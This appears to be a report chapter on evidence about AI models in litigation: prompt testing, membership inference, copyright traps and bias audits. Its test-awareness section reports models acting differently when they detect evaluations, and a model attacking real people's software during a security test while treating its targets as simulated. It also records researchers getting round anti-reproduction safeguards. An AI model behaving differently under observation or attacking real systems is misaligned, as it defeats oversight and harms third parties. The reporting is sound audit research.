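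In *Concord*, the publishers planned to call investigators who had used prompts that "anyone could do" to obtain lyrics even after Anthropic added guardrails. Judge van Keulen saw that this raised the question of whether ordinary users *would* write such prompts. She wrote that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was "entitled to discover the ...", according to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026). *Split decision* (2025), a post on the AI copyright litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, points out that an investigator who succeeded with every prompt has much better evidence than one who succeeded with 1% of them.

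Even if investigators report every prompt they tried, the rate they find applies only to those prompts. To learn how often ordinary users get lyrics, the publishers need records of real use, such as the Claude sample. In the cases against OpenAI, a New York court ordered the company to produce 20 million logs of ChatGPT use.

### Whether it is the same model

A developer can also object that the tester examined a different system from the one that did the harm, since an update can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked GPT-4 in March and June 2023 whether various numbers were prime, and at first reported that its accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then noticed that every number in the test was prime. The March version tended to answer yes whatever the number, and the June version tended to answer no,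 so neither was much good at the task. Chen and his co-authors had found a real change in behaviour, but testing only primes made it look like a loss of ability.

The model a person used may also no longer be available in the app. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it in the API at that time. The API version lacks ChatGPT's system prompt, its memory of earlier conversations and some of its filters. ChatGPT may also pass a message to a different model depending on the subject. API results, whether harmful or harmless, are therefore weak evidence of what a teenager saw in the app. A careful tester also runs some of the same prompts through the app and checks whether the results agree.

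A court could also order a developer to run a tester's prompts on the old model, if the developer still has it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. With a preserved copy and the original system prompt, the two sides could settle many of these arguments by experiment.

Testing the newer model is useful in fewer ways. If the newer model fails much less often, the claimant may want to argue that the developer could have made the earlier one equally reliable. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars using later improvements to prove negligence or a defect, but a judge can admit them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. California's equivalent rule does not apply to strict liability claims, which helps the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco.

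Statistical tests can show whether two interfaces serve the same model. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed one in 2024. The tester sends the same prompts to both interfaces and measures how similar the replies are within each interface and between the two. If the model is the same, replies from different interfaces should resemble each other about as much as replies from one interface do. The tester then repeatedly shuffles the labels that mark which interface each reply came from, and counts how often chance alone produces a difference between the two groups as large as the original one.

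Gao and her co-authors tried this on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download for comparison. Eleven gave replies that differed statistically from those produced by Meta's own weights. Companies sometimes compress a model to save money, or modify it in other ways, without telling customers.

A closed model has no public copy to compare with, but an outsider who saved a large batch of replies in 2025 can compare new replies with them to test whether the model behind the same name has changed. The test does not show whether a change affected the behaviour in dispute, and it can miss changes. With about ten replies per prompt, it typically detected the alterations the test's designers made about 77% of the time, so finding no difference does not prove that the model is the same.

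### Test awareness

Recent models often detect that they are being tested, and they may behave differently as a result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports an example in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

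Anthropic's own figure is lower because it counts only cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice. Its investigators looked for these cases using tools that read a model's internal activity. They found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

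If a model behaves better when it detects a test, an outsider's count will understate its failure rate. Suppose the model detects a share a of the tests and never fails in those. If its failure rate with real users is p, the tester will measure only p(1 − a). With a at 96%, the true rate would be 25 times the measured one, and 300,000 trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one in 4,000. Assuming the model never fails in tests it detects is close to the worst case, because a model that mentions it might be in a test does not necessarily change what it does.

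Models can also behave worse when they think they are being tested. In July 2026 an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, attacked real people's software during one of AISI's security tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. A developer could use such reasoning to argue that the model would never have attacked targets it believed were real. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

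AISI and Anthropic mostly tested models in staged scenarios, which contain more clues that they are tests than a short message from someone who seems to be an unhappy teenager. The 96% figure therefore probably does not apply to tests that use such messages. An outsider can reduce the clues further by using real conversations, with their spelling mistakes and changes of subject, and by not sending hundreds of near-identical prompts from one account. Otherwise, the developer might spot the tester even if the model does not, and may take advantage of that, as Volkswagen did when software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted.

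### How much access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a system unless the auditor makes further assumptions. The 3/n rule can bound the failure rate only because it assumes that future prompts will come from the same population as the test prompts. A strange string of characters that no tester would think to try might still cause a failure every time.

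Sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user, illustrates the advantage of looking inside a model. A black-box tester worried that a model favours conservatives or liberals can only collect examples of its replies. With white-box access, the tester can check whether the model's internal activity contains any information about the user's politics. If it doesn't, the model can't be tailoring its replies to those politics, and that is stronger evidence than any number of fair-looking replies. Researchers cannot yet interpret large models well enough to answer most questions that clearly.

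Cen and Alur, by contrast, treat black-box access as the minimum for every auditor. They point out that the same training data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so an auditor who sees only the data or procedure cannot tell what the released model does. The model's replies are direct evidence. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, which shows how the car performs without requiring the maker to hand over the designs. The same test also works on the next model and costs little to repeat.

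The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or practices, and that some audits need more access. They would first decide what the audit must establish and how much error it can tolerate, then determine what extra information the test needs. Casper and colleagues expect auditors to need much more than black-box access whenever the stakes are high.

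Cen and Alur overstate their case when they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. That is doubtful because a model may act differently when it detects a test, and because an API can differ from the app. They leave the problem of developers gaming an audit to future work.

The main argument of Casper and colleagues weakens a plaintiff's case less than it seems to, because a plaintiff usually wants to prove that a failure exists, and black-box testing can do that. It is harder for a developer to prove that a product is safe, since no number of good replies can establish it. Cen and Alur make a related point about New York City's law on hiring tools, which requires "statistically significant" bias audits. If the auditor starts by assuming that a tool is fair, a significant result can show only that it is unfair, so an employer does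 best by releasing as little data as possible.

More access can also come with conditions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's internal risk report in 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions, but either side in a lawsuit could still ask a METR witness about the arrangement. METR expects different terms in future. An outsider with an ordinary account sees much less but does not have to show the developer the results before publishing them.

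### The tester's legal position

An outsider who tests the public model has agreed to the developer's terms of service. OpenAI's consumer terms have forbidden users to extract output automatically or bypass protective measures, and a serious test may require both. In the New York Times lawsuit, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had used "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use", The Decoder reported. American courts do not generally exclude evidence from a civil case just because someone broke a contract to get it. But the developer can close the tester's account and might sue for breach of contract.

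Researchers who breach a website's terms are less likely to face criminal liability than they once were. They long feared that such a breach would count as a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law more narrowly and held that a person does not break it by misusing information they are entitled to obtain, though it left some questions about contractual limits open.

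Musk's companies show how a hostile developer can hinder outside research. X sued CCDH in 2023 over how it had collected data for earlier research on hate speech. A judge dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending when CCDH published its Grok estimate. Oliver Marsh of the research group AlgorithmWatch writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked the group's research on sexual images made without consent. A small organisation may give up a project because of the cost of defending such a suit, even one it would win.

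In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for testers. Developers would promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith and reporting flaws responsibly. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter in support. That year the US copyright authorities declined to create a related exemption that would have let AI researchers bypass technical protections. A voluntary safe harbour would help academics most. Claimants would be safer with a statute, because a developer could refuse to treat someone gathering evidence for a lawsuit against it as a good-faith tester.

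Lawyers who test a model also risk having to show the other side their failed tests. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors claimed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books, and they attached prompts and summaries to their complaint as proof. OpenAI asked for all their other prompts, including those that had not worked. A magistrate judge granted the request in June 2024, but District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed that order in August, according to eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024). She held that the prompts were opinion work product, which an opponent can almost never obtain, because the authors' lawyers had written them and they revealed the lawyers' thinking about how to question ChatGPT. The authors did have to disclose the prompts behind the examples in their complaint, according to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt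 Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026).

The protection weakens once a party relies on the testing at trial. In May 2025 Judge van Keulen followed *Tremblay* and refused to make the music publishers hand over their unsuccessful prompts. They had already produced nearly 5,000 prompts that they relied on. By December the publishers had decided to call their investigators as witnesses. She then ordered the publishers to produce every prompt, successful or not, that investigators and client witnesses had submitted after the suit began. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that the order covers prompts that lawyers drafted and investigators then used. She required only counts for the testing before the suit, which the publishers would use mainly to show how easy it was to get lyrics.

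A claimant's lawyers can therefore explore a model privately, but they should expect to disclose any test that a witness describes to the jury. Federal rules also require most hired experts to disclose the facts and data they considered in forming their opinions. It is safer for the expert to design a new test, rather than repeat the prompts that worked for the lawyers, and to log every attempt from the beginning.

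## Working out from outputs what a model was trained on

Most writers and publishers who suspect a developer trained a model on their work have weaker evidence than the New York Times, which got ChatGPT to reproduce its articles. They can't search the training data without a court order, so they have to infer what was in it from the model's behaviour. They can look for passages of their work in its outputs, test whether it predicts their work suspiciously well, or plant marked text before training and check the model for it later. With each method, they have to guard against accusing a developer that never used their work.

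### Regurgitation

The argument from regurgitation is that a model could not reproduce so much of a text by chance. Suppose a model that had never seen an article could guess each next word correctly one time in three. Its chance of guessing 50 words in a row would be about 1 in 7 × 10²³. In a standard copyright notice, where it might guess each word correctly 95% of the time, the chance would be about 8%. For the argument to work, the passage therefore has to be hard to guess as well as long.

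*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough formula for the chance that at least one of a tester's prompts makes a model produce a text it was not trained on. If the tester tries P prompts, and U different continuations are about equally plausible, this false-positive rate is at most about P/U. When U is 7 × 10²³, the rate is negligible even with 10,000 prompts. But if the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it, there is only one plausible continuation, and the output proves nothing about training. In practice nobody can count U, and some continuations are always more likely than others, so the formula mainly explains why testers prefer long, unusual passages and short prompts. The tester also has to turn off web search, or the chatbot may look the text up.

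A developer can still say that the text came from somewhere else, since news articles and novels are often quoted, republished, or pirated. In 2025 Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues identified passages that a model had completed word for word, removed them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed many of the removed passages. Near-copies and overlapping fragments had stayed in the data. A long match is therefore strong evidence that the developer trained on some copy of the words, but weak evidence of which copy.

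How a developer obtained a book can decide a copyright case. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. A model's output would look the same whether the developer had bought the book or pirated it.

### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation in models whose weights anyone can download. They took passages from Books3, a collection of pirated books, and split each into a 50-token prompt and the 50 tokens that followed. Tokens are words or parts of words, and 50 of them make about 38 words. With the weights, they could calculate the probability that a model would continue the prompt with exactly the same 50 tokens as the book.

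For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was at least one half for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, such passages covered only 0.13% of the book. Kadrey was the lead plaintiff in a copyright suit against Meta, which had downloaded his books from pirate libraries. A model can evidently be trained on a book and reproduce almost none of it, so failing to extract a book's text is weak evidence that the developer didn't train on it.

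Closed models are harder to study, partly because developers add safeguards against reproducing books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four closed models on 13 books, 11 of which were still in copyright in the United States (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave the model only a few words from the start of each book and asked it to continue. To rule out coincidence, they counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the same order. The table gives their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

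| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest passage (words) | Had to get around safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text, since 4% of this book is about 3,200 words. A claimant could also afford the experiment, as the main runs cost between $1.37 for GPT-4.1 and about $120 for Claude.

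Harry Potter is unusual in how much of it models reproduce. Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly books that Llama had memorised heavily, yet most of their attempts recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of which, the Harry Potter novel and *1984*, are in copyright. The researchers recovered nothing from any of the four models for *The Duchess War*, a historical romance that was also in Books3.

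As a check, the researchers ran the same test on a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had finished training. Every attempt failed, as expected. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* was a stricter check. It had the right characters and a similar plot, but no passage that matched the book for long enough to count. A model could learn the characters and plot from reviews and fan sites, so proving that it trained on the book requires output that reproduces the author's words, even though a jury might take the similarity for copying.

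Evidence like this could have helped the American authors who sued Anthropic and Meta. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence of the models reproducing their books. Both companies won on fair use for training, though Anthropic still faced claims over its pirated library and later settled them.

### Memory or ordinary prediction

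Shorter matches make it easier to argue that the model was only predicting likely words. Newspaper prose is full of stock phrases, and a good model may complete 20 or 30 words of a routine court report without having been trained on it. Cen and colleagues propose testing this explanation by comparing models of similar size released before and after the article appeared. They reason that passages only the later models can complete were probably memorised, but they have not tried the test.

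Suppose a publisher takes 200 short passages from 2022. A model trained on data up to 2021 completes four of them, and a model of the same size trained on data up to 2023 completes 30. The older model must have completed its four by ordinary prediction. But the developer can say that the newer model is better at predicting all text and was trained on information about events in 2022. The publisher could answer by testing the newer model on 200 unpublished passages its reporters wrote that year. If it completes only six of those, ordinary prediction probably accounts for about six of the 30, and the other 24 need another explanation.

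Using an earlier model as a control would work best for passages of medium length, because a match of several hundred words hardly needs one. It also doesn't show which copy of the text the developer used. The main practical obstacle is access to the earlier model, since a developer that has retired it can say that running it is impossible or too expensive. Cen and colleagues would then let the developer offer a substitute, such as a limited search of the training data, as long as the substitute could prove the same point.

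### Membership inference

Kadrey's experience suggests that most authors will never get a long passage out of a model. Membership inference doesn't require the model to reproduce text. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used a model's predictions to work out whether a given record had been in its training data. They tried this on models trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where just learning that someone is in the data reveals something private.

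For text, the simplest test uses the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a passage. The tester calculates it by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next word. A loss of 2.1 means the model typically gave the right word about a one in eight chance. Training reduces the loss on the training texts, so, as *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains, texts with a lower loss are on average more likely to have been in the data.

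One article's loss means little by itself. If an article from 2019 has a loss of 2.1, the model may have trained on it, or the article may just be plainly written. To find out, the tester needs similar articles that were definitely not in the training data. The result is unusual if only two out of 100 of those articles have a loss of 2.1 or less, but worthless as evidence if 40 do.

Using articles published after training ended to estimate a test's error rate can make the rate look too low. The model can't have seen these articles, but they are also full of people and events it knows nothing about, which raises their loss. Suppose that five out of 100 new articles have a loss below 2.5. The tester treats anything below 2.5 as training data and expects to be wrong about 5% of unused articles. Suppose also that the developer never used the newspaper's 2019 articles. The model still learned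 about 2019 from other websites, so perhaps 60 out of 100 of those articles also fall below 2.5. The tester would wrongly identify all 60 as training data while telling the court that the error rate was 5%.

Researchers have also made this mistake. In 2024, Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr examined the collections of texts that others had used to evaluate membership tests. They found that simple programs could separate the supposed training texts from the rest without querying a model, using clues such as dates, and often did so better than the published tests.

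### Whether the comparison can be repaired

Das, Zhang and Tramèr, with Gautam Kamath, later argued that membership inference can never prove that a large commercial model was trained on a particular piece of ordinary text. The relevant error rate is the chance that the same model would have predicted the text just as well if it had been trained without it. To measure that, someone would have to retrain the model without the text, probably many times. Outsiders don't have the data or the training procedure, and the cost would be prohibitive even if they did.

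Zhang and colleagues consider getting around this problem by comparing texts from just before the training cutoff with texts from just after it. This removes most of the difference in dates, but it can't show whether the model was trained on older articles. Developers' official cutoffs are also unreliable, since OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its training data may date from after the cutoff. And the developer may have collected a website a year before the cutoff, in which case the test would examine only articles the developer never collected.

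Authors could instead compare a published text with their own unpublished drafts. The final version is usually more polished, though, which may lower its loss. A more serious problem is that people write about published books, so a model can learn details of a book without training on it. Zhang and colleagues use Harry Potter as an example. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and might equally well have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every line of her books from its training data, the model would still predict the real text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because it would have been trained on thousands of web pages about Harry Potter. The authors in *Tremblay* faced the same difficulty when they offered ChatGPT's summaries of their books as proof, because a model could write a summary from a Wikipedia page.

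Several later studies try to meet these objections. Bihe Zhao, Pratyush Maini and colleagues (2025) generate the missing comparison texts with an AI model trained to continue the author's writing, then correct for the difference between human and generated prose. They also test many texts together. A method that ranks a training text above another text 55% of the time is nearly useless for one article, but over 1,000 independent pairs it should be right about 550 times, which would rarely happen by chance. The generated texts kept false positives low in their experiments, where they knew which texts the model had been trained on. With a closed model, outsiders cannot check whether the correction worked, and a small bias affecting every pair would also look like strong evidence after 1,000 pairs.

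Another fix is to compare two models. Sruly Rosenblat, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss (2025) quizzed OpenAI's models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, asking them to pick the real passage from among paraphrases. The quiz doesn't require the probability of each word in a supplied text, which developers of closed models generally don't give customers. GPT-4o's answers ranked paywalled material from before its training cutoff above later material 82% of the time. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model with the same cutoff, did no better than chance, which suggests that GPT-4o's result wasn't just due to the older passages being easier to identify. The larger model may still be better at using clues about dates, and pirated copies of the books were available online. Tim O'Reilly also founded the publisher, so OpenAI could easily question his impartiality in cross-examination.

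Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) used the most expensive method, training many comparison models with up to a billion parameters to see how a model behaves with and without a given text in its training data. In realistic conditions, even this test ranked a text the model was trained on above one it wasn't less than 70% of the time. An outsider could not train comparison models at the scale of a commercial model.

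None of these studies resolves the central objection that nobody can measure the error rate for the closed model in dispute. A claimant who relies on membership inference alone will probably lose. But civil courts don't require statistical certainty, and a careful test of thousands of articles could still help persuade a judge to order a search of the training data.

### Text planted in advance

A publisher that acts before training can avoid the comparison problem by creating the comparison texts itself. It picks a string of characters at random from a large set, hides the string in the code of a web page, and keeps a record of the set. After the model is released, a tester measures the model's loss on the planted string and on the unused ones, then ranks them from lowest to highest. If the developer never used the page, the planted string is no more likely to rank first than any other,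 and its chance of ranking in the top k of N strings is k/N. With 999 unused strings, its chance of ranking first is therefore one in 1,000. The tester can calculate these odds without knowing anything about the training data.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site could add a random nine-digit number to every article. This works because the numbers are chosen at random and nobody quotes or discusses a meaningless string. The publisher also has to prove that it did not choose the numbers afterwards, for example by giving a third party the list before publication.

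A model may not memorize a string that appears only once in its training data. In 2024, Matthieu Meeus and colleagues planted sentences, which they call copyright traps, in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They could not detect medium-length sentences even after 100 repetitions. They had some success with longer ones repeated 1,000 times, but developers routinely remove repeated text from their data and may strip out hidden text. The test also needs word probabilities, which a closed model may not provide. A court could order the developer to run the test and report only the rank, which would reveal very little about the model.

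Watermarking spreads the mark through the whole text. An AI model rewrites the text using a secret key that makes it favour certain words, and the tester later counts those words in the suspect model's output. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, unmarked writing would contain about nine favoured words, but the sample had 28. That would happen by chance in fewer than one in a trillion samples. Testers can detect the mark when as little as 5% of the training text carries it, but that is a very large share for any one publisher.

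Saksham Rastogi, Pratyush Maini and Danish Pruthi (2025) make several watermarked rewordings of a text, publish one and keep the others private. They then compare the model's loss on the published version with its loss on the private ones. They detected test questions that made up less than 0.001% of the training data. The method suits makers of exams and datasets better than novelists, who are unlikely to let an AI model reword their books.

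Hidden marks in a text can prove that someone copied it, but that proof may not be enough to win a lawsuit. The lyrics website Genius varied the apostrophes in some of its lyrics to spell "red handed" in Morse code, and then found the same pattern in Google's search results. Its lawsuit failed because Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, and the courts held that federal copyright law displaced its claim for breach of contract.

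### Two judgments in November 2025

The Munich Regional Court ruled on November 11, 2025 in a case that GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of well-known German songs. According to Klos (2025), in *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*, OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics, so GEMA did not have to prove it. The parties argued over whether the models had memorised them.

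GEMA's evidence was the models' answers to simple prompts, listed in datenrecht.ch's *LG München*, that asked for a song's lyrics, its chorus, or its first and second verses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the models repeatedly gave similar answers without searching the web. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court compared the answers with the originals and held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance.

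The judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), treats such a comparison as enough to convince a court under section 286 of the German code of civil procedure. In principle, that section requires more than the American "more likely than not" test, because the judge must be personally convinced. The court held that the memorised lyrics were themselves copies, without needing to settle how the models store text. OpenAI has appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

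On November 4, 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled in London in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, alleged that Stability AI had used about 12 million of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had good evidence of training, since some early versions of the model produced images with a recognisable Getty watermark, and Stability admitted using at least some of Getty's pictures.

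Getty dropped its copyright claim over the training of Stability's model because British copyright law covers copying in the United Kingdom, and Getty eventually accepted that it had no evidence that the training took place there. Shoosmiths' *Getty Images v Stability AI* says Stability had suggested that it used cloud servers abroad. Getty also dropped its copyright claim over the model's outputs. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Stability had blocked the type of prompts involved, so Getty already had the result it had sought from the court.

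Prompting the model could not have filled that gap. A generated picture with a Getty watermark shows what the model was trained on but not where the training took place, and a claimant needs the developer's records or witnesses to prove that. GEMA did not have to prove where training took place because its claims concerned the lyrics in the models and in their outputs.

Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy, imported into the country. The judge rejected it because the model's weights do not store the photographs, but she found limited trade mark infringement over the watermarks. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that in December 2025 she allowed Getty to appeal on the copyright point and recorded in her order that the court had never decided the abandoned claims. Getty took the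 case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, but a win there would not revive the claim about training.

On July 31, 2026, the Munich court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music, even though the training took place in the United States. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls this the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can create liability under German copyright law. The judges heard some of the research on extracting training data from models and compared a model to a compressed music file, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). But Suno, like OpenAI, had not disputed that the songs were in its training data, so neither Munich case tested whether outputs alone would convince a court when a developer denies using the work. The Suno judgment is not final either.

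## Patterns in the decisions a model makes about people

Someone turned down by a screening model for a job, a flat or an insurance payment usually gets only a form letter, whereas a novelist can compare a model's output with the book. It's also impossible to tell from one refusal whether the decision depended on something about that person or about a group they belong to. Criminal defendants have the same problem with the risk scores some judges use in sentencing. Claimants therefore look for a pattern across many people, but the employer, landlord, insurer or software company holds the records needed to find one.

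### Proving a disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers discrimination at work based on race, sex, religion and national origin. To prove disparate impact under it, the claimant must identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves this, the claimant can still win by showing that an alternative would meet the same need with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Housing cases follow much the same sequence. In age cases, the employer wins if it proves that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

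Under Title VII, a claimant challenging a closed model may not have to identify which of its inputs caused the harm. If the claimant shows that nobody can separate the elements of the decision process for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. Proving a less discriminatory alternative is harder. The claimant usually has to show that a differently trained model would choose equally good workers with a smaller gap between groups, which requires the developer's data or internal tests.

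Two measures of the disparity are common. Under federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A significance test divides the gap between two groups' rates by its standard error, √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)], where p is the overall selection rate and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Courts often look for a result of about two or more, which corresponds to the 5% significance level.

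Suppose an employer's model passes 150 of 600 white applicants (25%) and 70 of 400 Black applicants (17.5%) to the interview stage. The ratio of the two rates is 0.70, and the gap of 7.5 percentage points is 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 200 tries. The table compares this employer with a smaller and a much larger one.

| White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Ratio | Gap in standard errors |
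|---|---|---|---|
| 150 of 600 (25%) | 70 of 400 (17.5%) | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| 15 of 60 (25%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| 15,000 of 60,000 (25%) | 9,600 of 40,000 (24%) | 0.96 | 3.6 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but chance would produce its gap more than a third of the time. The large employer passes the rule with a gap that chance would almost never produce. Neither measure explains why a gap exists. An employer can reply that the white applicants had more experience, or that more of the Black applicants sought the most competitive jobs. An expert needs the applications to test either reply.

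New York City's law on hiring tools was meant to make such ratios public, but when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found published audits from only 18. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, which leaves more of them to private plaintiffs and the states.

### Building a case without the records

Derek Mobley's case against Workday started with his own job rejections. He is Black, over 40 and disabled, and in 2023 he sued the company, whose software employers use to screen applicants, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports his allegation that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him.

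It is hard to say how unusual that is. If applicants like him normally get an interview 5% of the time, the chance of 100 straight rejections is about 0.6%. If the rate is 2%, the chance is about 13%. Even a very unlikely run wouldn't show whether the cause was his race, age, disability or a badly written CV. The timing of one rejection is more informative. It arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no person read the application.

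That was enough for Judge Rita Lin, in a California federal court, to let the disparate impact claims go ahead in July 2024 on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. With that many applications, almost any gap between groups would be statistically significant, so the parties would argue mainly about its size and cause.

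In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Workday had argued California's civil rights laws didn't apply, a position Lin called "odd" for a company based there. These rulings concern what Mobley may try to prove and do not establish that Workday's tools disadvantage anyone.

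Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, the homeowners suing State Farm, had evidence from a survey. In 2021, researchers at New York University commissioned a poll of about 800 of the insurer's policyholders in the Midwest. Cen and colleagues report that white homeowners in the poll were almost a third more likely to have a claim processed in under a month, and Black homeowners were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork.

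A survey doesn't require records that the insurer controls, but this one relies on people's memories of their claims. It is also small. If 150 of the respondents were Black, the margin of error for a percentage near 50% of their answers would be about eight points. Black and white homeowners may also have had different kinds of damage, and policyholders can't report which software handled their claims. Even so, in September 2023 a federal judge in Illinois found that the survey, together with the allegations about State Farm's automated tools, was enough to let a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act proceed. Whether Huskey and Wynn can represent other policyholders was still undecided when Cen and colleagues wrote in 2026.

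In *Louis v. SafeRent*, the claimants based their argument on the inputs to the score. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, lost a flat because SafeRent's tenant screening software gave her 324 points and the landlord required 443. She didn't know how the software weighed its inputs, but she knew it used credit history, and public statistics show that Black and Hispanic people have lower credit scores on average. She also alleged that the software ignored the voucher, which would have covered most of her rent.

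A federal judge let the main housing claims against SafeRent proceed in 2023. The company settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not score applicants with vouchers unless an outside organisation has validated the score. Because the case settled, no court decided whether general figures on credit scores can prove what one company's software does.

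### Paired testing

An outsider who can submit applications can test for discrimination without access to anyone's records. In a paired test, the tester sends two applications that are identical except for one trait, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race, and repeats this many times. Fair housing groups have long done the same with actors posing as tenants. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a tester who is lied to because of race can sue, even if they never wanted the flat.

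The significance test counts only the pairs of applications that get different outcomes. If 100 of 1,000 pairs do, and the white applicant is chosen in 65 of them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.3% of the time. Because the two applications in each pair have the same qualifications, the employer can't attribute the result to differences in experience.

Such tests are cheap to run on language models. In a 2025 study, Jiafu An and colleagues randomly assigned names suggesting race and sex to about 361,000 CVs, then asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score them. The models tended to score women higher, and Black men lower, than equally qualified white men. At a given cut-off score, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

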